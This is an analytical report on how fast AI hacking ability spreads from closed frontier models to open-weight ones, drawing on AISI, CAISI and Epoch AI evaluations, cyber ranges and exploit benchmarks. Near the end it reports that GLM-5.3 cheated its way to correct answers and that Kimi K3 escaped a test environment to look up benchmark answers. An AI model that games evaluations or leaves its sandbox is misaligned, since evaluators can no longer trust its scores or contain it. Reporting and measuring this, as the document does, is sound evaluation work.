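The formula for repeated tries is usually too optimistic, because the tries share a model, a harness and a target. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per try against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, but ten tries succeed only 45% of the time, not the 65% the formula gives. If it always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the others, tries after the first add nothing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when tries share conditions that affect success, the true chance of at least one success can't be higher than the formula gives.

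*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two copies of one model fail on the same task, though not in hacking. Across 6,000 missions, one copy failed 39.4% and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The copies worked in series, which may have linked their results more closely than separate attempts would. Using models from different companies reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. An attacker, or a defender searching for vulnerabilities, may therefore gain more from trying a different model than from running the same one again.

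Splitting the effort across several attempts can also reduce the chance of success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with several short ones for the same total number of tokens. Short attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment that changes as it acts. That comparison left out the cyber tests, but the same problem arises in The Last Ones, where no run has succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A single run of 100 million tokens might succeed, but dividing that budget into ten runs would leave each with only 10 million, too few for any of them to succeed.

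### Do evaluators underrate open-weight models?

If harnesses and token limits matter this much, testing every model in the same way may be unfair to some of them. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 well below the latest frontier models. One objection is that Kimi K3 writes a lot of text and may have run out of tokens when it could still have made progress. GLM-5.2 reportedly loses track of its task in long sessions, which a harness designed for it might prevent.

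AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the open-weight models' maximum ability, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. The coding results suggest that the choice of harness could contribute to this. A harness that halves the tokens Kimi K3 needs for each solved task has much the same effect as doubling its token budget, which would add about five percentage points at the rate in AISI's example.

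Other evidence suggests that open-weight models' untapped hacking ability is not enormous. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as good at hacking as they could make it, to see the worst that others might do with it. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold. That experiment is more than a year old, and newer open-weight models may have more untapped ability.

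Closed models are underrated too. AISI uses a simple harness for all its models, and the newest gain the most from higher token limits. Better testing would probably raise the scores of both open and closed models, and could widen or narrow the gap. Booz Allen admits it has not tested open-weight or Chinese models in optimised harnesses, though it suspects fully capable combinations of the two already exist.

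On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better harness might make up for poor planning but is much less likely to make up for a missing skill.

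## How do abilities reach smaller models, and how long does it take?

All kinds of abilities, including hacking, spread from frontier models to cheaper and downloadable ones. Estimates of how long this takes range from two months to almost two years, largely because researchers measured different things.

### Lag and gap

If a frontier model reaches some level in January and an open-weight model reaches it in July, the lag is six months. The gap is the difference between the two models' scores on the same day.

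A constant lag can go with a widening gap. Suppose that the best closed model's time horizon doubles every six months, and that the best open-weight model always follows six months behind:

| Months from start | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 18 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

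The open-weight model's time lag never grows, but its capability gap with the frontier grows eightfold. A software maker can use the lag to estimate how long it has before today's frontier ability is widely available. The gap indicates how much more frontier models can do in the meantime.

If scores rise at a steady pace, the score gap between smaller models and the frontier equals the time lag multiplied by that pace. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At that pace, a six-month lag means a gap of seven points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became 90% faster in April 2024. Before then, the same lag would have meant a gap of about four points.

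The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model scored 60.

The lag also depends on which model's release it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag was more than eight months counting from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had matched, and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, whose score it had not reached.

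Researchers can only measure a lag after it has ended. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from spring 2026, calls its estimates backward-looking for this reason. People usually want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but the estimates only show how long ago closed models first had the abilities of today's best open-weight models.

### Estimates since 2024

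The table lists general estimates, not specific to hacking. "Any size" includes open-weight models that need a data centre to run.

| Estimate | Models that follow | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Open-weight, any size | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Open-weight, small enough for one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight, any size | 3 months on average |
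| *How far behind are open models*, spring 2026 | Open-weight, any size | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight, any size | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, open-weight | 6 months |

Part of the fall from 5–22 months to 3 or 4 comes from a change of method. The later figures are averages over a single index and use a lenient definition of catching up. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. An open-weight model could score somewhat lower and still count as level if the uncertainty in the scores allowed for a tie.

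When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) also suggests a lag longer than four months, since the frontier takes about seven months to rise by that much. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate similarly put the lag at three months but the gap at 7 points, which is six months of frontier progress at the recent pace.

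A lag of six or seven months also fits other evidence better. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. It also lists a similar lag for hacking.

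It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and that it had grown since.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

Most of these open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The card's 32 gigabytes of memory must hold the model's parameters, compressed to about half a byte each, as well as the model's working record of the text so far and some supporting software. Epoch AI calculated that a model of up to about 40 billion parameters would fit.

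The lag for these models depended on the test. It was 6.3 months on a general index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of exam-style questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

That calculation allowed for only about 8,000 tokens of text. Epoch AI notes that the working record for 20,000 tokens would take about 15 gibibytes instead of 6.6. By the same arithmetic, this would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Long attacks involve far more text, so a model that fits on the card for short questions may not fit for a long task unless its user shrinks the record.

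Epoch AI has not updated this estimate, but its May 2026 data allow a rough check. A 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, offered as a hosted service in February 2026, scored 144.9 on the index, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. The lag was therefore 11 months. One model with a wide margin of error can't establish a trend, but this result gives no sign that small models have been catching up faster.

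OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model, in March 2026. On Epoch AI's index, it scored slightly above o3, a frontier model from 11 months earlier, and slightly below GPT-5, from seven months earlier. Its lag was therefore between seven and 11 months, no shorter than that of the best open-weight models.

### Why benchmarks can make the lag look too short

Developers know which public benchmarks their customers look at. They may train a model on similar questions, or keep whichever training methods raise those scores. The questions themselves may also end up in the training data. In each case the score rises more than the model's general ability.

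Even a small score increase distorts the measured lag. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises a little over one point a month, so a model that gains three extra points from test preparation appears two and a half months closer to the frontier than it is.

CAISI (2026) provides the clearest example. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 fell furthest behind on unfamiliar work. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

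*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag about twice as long on private tests as on public ones. It also notes that private tests may instead underrate open-weight models, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results.

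Epoch AI warned in 2025 that small models are more likely than large ones to be optimised for specific benchmarks, so the real lag for models that run on a gaming graphics card may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

Every estimate is also biased because developers don't always release their best models, and an unreleased model usually has too few public scores to be included. When the best model is unreleased, the lag behind it is longer than the lag behind the best released model.

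### Where does "12 to 18 months" come from?

None of the studies above arrived at the commonly quoted figure of 12 to 18 months for frontier abilities to reach smaller models. It may be a rounded version of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, which has a midpoint of 13.5 months.

It fits one series fairly well, the user ratings of small open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemma 2 27B was the first model small enough to run on a gaming card that matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena, 12 months after that version's release. Models that small took 16 months to match the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 10 months to match GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

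The estimate of 12 to 18 months is too long for large open-weight models in 2026. Their lag is 8 to 10 months even on the private tests, and most other estimates are between 4 and 8 months. A company that expected 12 to 18 months before anyone could download a model as good as today's best might have only half that time.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for the same performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the rate differed between tasks. A tenfold fall over 23 months works out to about 3.3-fold a year. If prices kept falling at that rate, a run that costs $100 today would cost about $30 in a year and $9 in two.

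*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, while GPT-4.1, which performs about as well on many benchmarks, cost roughly a fifteenth as much. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found three open-weight models with ability comparable to leading closed models at between one-sixth and half of the price.

A lower price per token doesn't always make a model cheaper to use, because some models need more tokens to do the same work. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4, while OpenAI charged $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. But when CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both models solved, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

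Puri also studied more than 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard and found that the size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. That score reflects a modest level of ability, since the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to these benchmarks. The leaderboard also closed in February 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the newest models.

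### How abilities spread

Epoch AI estimates that better training methods and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Hardware improves too, but more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

Companies also copy one another. They read published research, hire each other's staff and work out how rivals' products function. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months. Simply knowing that something can be done may encourage others to put effort into it. But even a company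 that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model, which might take three months.

A third route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model learns from worked solutions it could not have produced itself. This can take relatively little text. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, though Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. An adviser to the US government made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

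How much of an ability survives distillation depends on the size of the new model and the difficulty of the task. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. The table shows their scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME is the harder one) and a set of advanced science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the original) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
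| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on the easier problems but lost almost two-thirds of it on the harder ones. Someone who tested only the easier problems would conclude that a model small enough to run on a phone already had the ability.

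Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company reach the same ability across a broad range of tasks with several times less computing power. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep all the abilities of the model it was distilled from.

### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that cheaper training need not erode the lead of the richest companies, because it has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so those with the largest budgets can also get better results.

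In their model, performance depends on investment through two steps. Money buys a number of computing operations, and training turns those operations into performance:

performance = *f*(*h*(investment))

Here *h* is how much computing a dollar buys, and *f* is how well the training method uses that computing. Both improve over time for everyone.

Suppose training a model with some new ability costs $1 billion today, and this cost falls by a factor of three every year. Three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. The last three columns show what each budget is worth at today's prices.

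| Year | Cost of the ability | $1 billion budget | $100 million budget | $10 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | $300 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | $900 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion | $2.7 billion | $270 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $81 billion | $8.1 billion | $810 million |

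The second developer can afford the ability after about 25 months and the third after about 50. When the second developer can afford it, the first can train a model that would have cost over $9 billion at the start, and its budget still buys ten times as much as the second's.

More generally, if one budget is *R* times larger than another and costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller developer is behind by

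lag = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*) years

If the second developer also doubled its budget every year, *g* would in effect be six instead of three, and the lag would fall to about 15 months.

Smaller developers have caught up faster than falling computing requirements alone would predict. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 25 months. GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind, which corresponds to a disadvantage of just 1.7 times. Distillation and copied methods could explain much of the difference, and tuning to benchmarks could explain some of it. The spending figures also include experiments and serving customers, so the gap in spending on training any one model may have been smaller.

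Pilz and colleagues discuss several ways reality departs from their simple model. The leaders have historically increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. Some improvements may also help large developers most. Epoch AI notes that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves more computing power as training runs get larger. Experiments with small language models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) fit this idea but don't prove it. Certain techniques together made training up to 3.5 times more efficient across the scales tested. Others, which should help mainly at large scale, made the smallest models worse and matched the standard method only as the models grew.

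A ceiling on performance has the opposite effect and lets everyone else catch up. Once a computer can read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, for example, spending more money barely improves it. When the best models score 100% on a benchmark, other models also appear to catch up, even if the underlying ability has no such limit.

The calculation above assumes that each developer has to train its own model. The largest exception is when a well-funded company releases its model's weights, because everyone else then pays only to run the model. The lag for users can fall in a single day from years to however long the company waited before the release.

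### What can slow the spread

Restricting access to a model delays copying as well as misuse. Distillation, the cheapest way to copy a model, requires collecting its outputs. Competitors can't do that when the developer gives the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can still work from public information or from the next model to go on general sale.

Distillation has limits. Epoch AI notes that strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This takes computing power and many practice tasks with checkable answers, and a company can't get either from a rival's outputs. A developer can also remove hacking material from the training data.

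The cost of running a model still matters after its public release. Kimi K3 is about 70 times too large for the gaming card in Epoch AI's study, and a company that rents out the necessary hardware could notice what its customers were doing. Such companies might therefore have some control over how the model is used, although Clark warned in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 would spread powerful AI beyond anyone's control.

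Hardware may also become scarcer. Epoch AI researchers estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world could generate was growing three- or fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If that continues, prices could stop falling even as models become more efficient. Chinese developers also face American export controls on advanced chips, and Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to narrow the gap much within two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has suggested that the gap may be widening. Smuggled or rented chips could weaken the controls.

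The lag also depends heavily on whether well-funded companies keep publishing their models. Meta's chief executive argued for open release in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly keeping its next generation closed, at least at first. Alibaba had shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu had moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the strongest open-weight developers stopped releasing models, the lag would grow by a month every month, however cheap training became, until someone else trained and published a comparable model.

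## How quickly has hacking ability reached open-weight models?

In 2026, open-weight models have usually reached a given level of hacking ability four to seven months after the best closed models. AISI published that estimate in July, and most later results fit it. But the lag varies by skill, and nobody has measured it for models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

### Short tasks and long attacks

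AISI tested two of the strongest open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek V4-Pro from April 2026 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 from June. The models attempted 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a compiled program works). Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and eight require an expert with more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

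GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months earlier, in February. The results were similar at all four levels of difficulty, so GLM-5.2 was not making up for failures on hard tasks with successes on easy ones. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's testers at CAISI also rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

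Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an earlier Zhipu model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. It also estimated that the frontier's time horizon has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so a model that far behind can manage tasks about half as long as those models can.

Both open-weight models were further behind on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in hacking even when it was released. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this range was therefore more than seven months, compared with the four to seven months that AISI gives for GLM-5.2. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

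For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Other results from that year varied by model and benchmark. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored below Claude Opus 4, released in May, on two hacking benchmarks, so it was more than five months behind. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released in August, scored 49.5% on Cybench, a set of puzzles, beating Opus 4's 46.9% after only three months. But on CVE-Bench, which uses publicly listed vulnerabilities, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

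A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can manage tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. In April the difference was probably larger, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just jumped above the trend. AISI warned that one could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would make the same jump as quickly.

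### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American institutes published their joint assessment, in which Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder reports that, with partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2%.

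Kimi K3's zero is weak evidence of a long lag. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April, also scored zero in Lee and Brumley's test with the standard harness. An open-weight model four to seven months behind in July would match closed models released from December to March, and none of the tested models from that period succeeded either. The result shows only that Kimi K3 had not yet reached a level that a single closed model had reached three months earlier.

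On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its average was one step higher than that of Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, so measured by full completion, Kimi K3 was only three months behind. The three-month figure depends on a single run, though. A model that finishes 10% of the time could easily have failed all ten attempts, in which case open-weight models would still not have caught up on full completion in July.

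The most capable closed models completed 28.5 steps on average. The 11.5-step gap understates their lead because later steps are harder. Those steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based its overall hacking rating on ExploitBench alone, so the rating is much less certain than those of other models.

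Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds a third test of long attacks, the company's CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to do so. GLM-5.2 had often scouted the target or completed an early stage, but it had solved no scenarios. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by about four to six months, depending on when in early 2026 the closed models first succeeded.

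Irregular suggests the gap between open-weight models and the frontier may be shrinking on some long tasks. The benchmark can't establish that yet, because it gives the lag for only one threshold, and showing a trend takes at least two lags. Kimi K3 also solved none of the harder FrontierCyber challenges, which involve real products, although it made progress on some. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 knew enough about security, and that the best closed models were ahead mainly because they were more reliable over long operations.

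### Complete exploits in August

Open-weight models did not stay at zero complete exploits for long. On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

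Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) then tested GLM-5.3 and concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had first announced this ability in Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the lag was four months if measured to Zhipu's announcement of GLM-5.3, and nearly five if measured to the release of the weights.

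Anthropic rated GLM-5.3 almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, according to an automated summary by the French site Le Fil IA (2026) of a report in The Decoder. A lighter version, Flash, produced a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that it was wise to restrict the release of Mythos Preview, but CAISI's separate tests supported the findings, which makes them much easier to believe.

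GLM-5.2 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities. Two months later, Zhipu had a model built on the same base that could write complete exploits. Further training was enough to add the skill, so GLM-5.2 was evidently not limited by the size of its base model. A score of zero for the best open-weight model can therefore be out of date within two months.

GLM-5.3's scores still warrant some caution. Irregular found that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks, but in separate evaluations it also broke its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Kimi K3 similarly got out of a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Unless evaluators check how a model reached its answers, cheating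 could make the lag look shorter than it is.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

The most direct comparison so far is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), which tested Moonshot's newest model, released on 23 October, against a closed model from June. Both models used the same harness and had no internet access. AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplies it.

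The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with the minimum protections that official guidance recommends, including antivirus software on every machine. The attack has 23 steps and starts inside the network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, averaging 20 and 19 steps, respectively. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no credentials, and the machines have up-to-date software. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished this version once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished it, though its best run reached step 21.

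These samples are small, so either model could be several times as reliable as the other. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate, and two in ten give an interval of 3% to 56%. The models' similar averages are better evidence that the two are close.

Both models failed all 12 of their attempts on the third range, Zero Energy, which rules out a success rate above about 22%. Two models that both score zero may still differ a great deal in ability, so this result adds little evidence that they are equal. It does show that both are weaker on this range than GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every run it completed.

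Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The July study had left open whether the jump of spring 2026 would reach open-weight models as quickly as earlier, smaller improvements had. At least for attacks on networks, it took about as long.

Faisal notes that AISI's December test did not cover exploit writing, and the only exploit score for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Moonshot's own benchmark.

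### Lags by level of ability

The table shows the number of months from the closed model's release to the open-weight model's release. "First" means first among the models evaluators tested.

| Level of ability | First closed model | First open-weight model | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, at the level of Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 5 |
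| Short tasks, at the level of Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| The Last Ones, as far as Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 |
| The Last Ones, 16 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |
| The Last Ones, at least one completion | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 |
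| CyScenarioBench, at least one scenario | Several, early 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 4 to 6 |
| Complete exploits for hard targets | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 |
| Doing Life, two or more completions in ten | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4.5 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None by December 2026 | More than 3 |

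Every completed lag is between three and seven months, much shorter than the commonly quoted 12 to 18 months. The rows are not independent, since Kimi K3 accounts for three of them. The lag for Doing Life may also be too low, because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro only with Mythos 5, and an older closed model might have completed the range too.

The table also leaves out open-weight models that did worse than the best open-weight models of their time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks but more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, so anyone planning around a particular model needs that model's own figures.

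### Why the lag differs between skills

GLM-5.2 tied with Opus 4.6 on short tasks but completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Small errors that add up over a long attack could explain this gap. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, the models' averages would correspond to success rates per step of about 92% for GLM-5.2, 95% for Opus 4.6, 96% for Kimi K3 and 99% for the best American models. On 70 short tasks, the difference between 92% and 95% is about two tasks, which an evaluator could easily attribute to chance, but in a 32-step attack it lowers the average by about five steps.

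By this account, an open-weight model can seem as good as a closed one at puzzles and still be months behind at complete attacks. But the steps vary in difficulty, and GLM-5.2 may simply have lacked the skill for step 12.

The short lag in the exploit results needs a different explanation. No model had the skill until April 2026, so in August an open-weight model could be at most four months behind. A lag can't be longer than the time since the ability first appeared, so evaluators who check soon after a breakthrough can find only a short lag or no match at all. This may explain some of the apparent narrowing since 2025, though AISI's comparison of short tasks does not depend on a new breakthrough.

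Exploit writing also involves more than one skill. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's browser vulnerabilities. But it solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house benchmark, which also requires arbitrary code execution but uses software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot allowed three attempts and gave the model a short hint. Together, these results suggest that Kimi K3 could exploit some real software but had particular trouble with Chrome's defences.

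### Do distilled models inherit gaps?

The Decoder offers another explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit results, based on the allegation that Moonshot distilled it from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit writing. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on general tests and still be weak at writing exploits. The joint test ran with the American models' filters off, so it measured an ability that a competitor could hardly have copied through the public service.

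If this happens often, distilled models should be further behind in hacking than in general ability, but the available figures suggest the opposite. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall in CAISI's tests and five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, although it did worse on the range. DeepSeek is the better test because Anthropic has accused it of distillation, in a statement that did not accuse Zhipu. However, the DeepSeek comparison mixes two evaluators' tests.

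A simpler explanation for Kimi K3's zero is that the skill was only three months old and almost no closed model had it either. If Kimi K3 did inherit a gap, it was temporary. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. That extra training raised the score on Moonshot's exploit benchmark from 33.3% to 81.0%. A company that can't copy another model's answers because they are blocked can still let its own model practise on tasks that a computer can check.

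### Removing hacking data from training

Moonshot says it tried to limit this ability. As it scaled up the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice problems, according to Maier. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

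Moonshot then compared the two versions on its in-house benchmark, a comparison few developers publish. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one solved 81.0%. The effect of the filtering was small. The unfiltered version scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points. On the log-odds scale that CAISI uses, that is about a quarter of the gain.

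Even that may overstate what the filtering did. Moonshot's scores for four models are 90.5%, 85.7%, 81.0% and 33.3%, which match 19, 18, 17 and 7 successes on 21 tasks. If the benchmark has 21 tasks, the whole effect of the filtering is a difference of two tasks, which could be due to chance. A multiple of 21 would also fit the scores, and nobody outside Moonshot can check the number of tasks because the benchmark is not public.

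The effect may have been so small because Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtering new training data does not erase what a model has already learned. The filter may also have missed some security material. Or exploit writing may rely mostly on general skills, such as reading code closely and testing ideas one after another, which the model learned from the programming tasks that Moonshot kept. If so, a developer could not remove much more hacking ability without also making the model worse at programming.

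The released version still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. AISI did not have the unfiltered version, so its test can't show whether the filtering affected the model's ability to attack networks.

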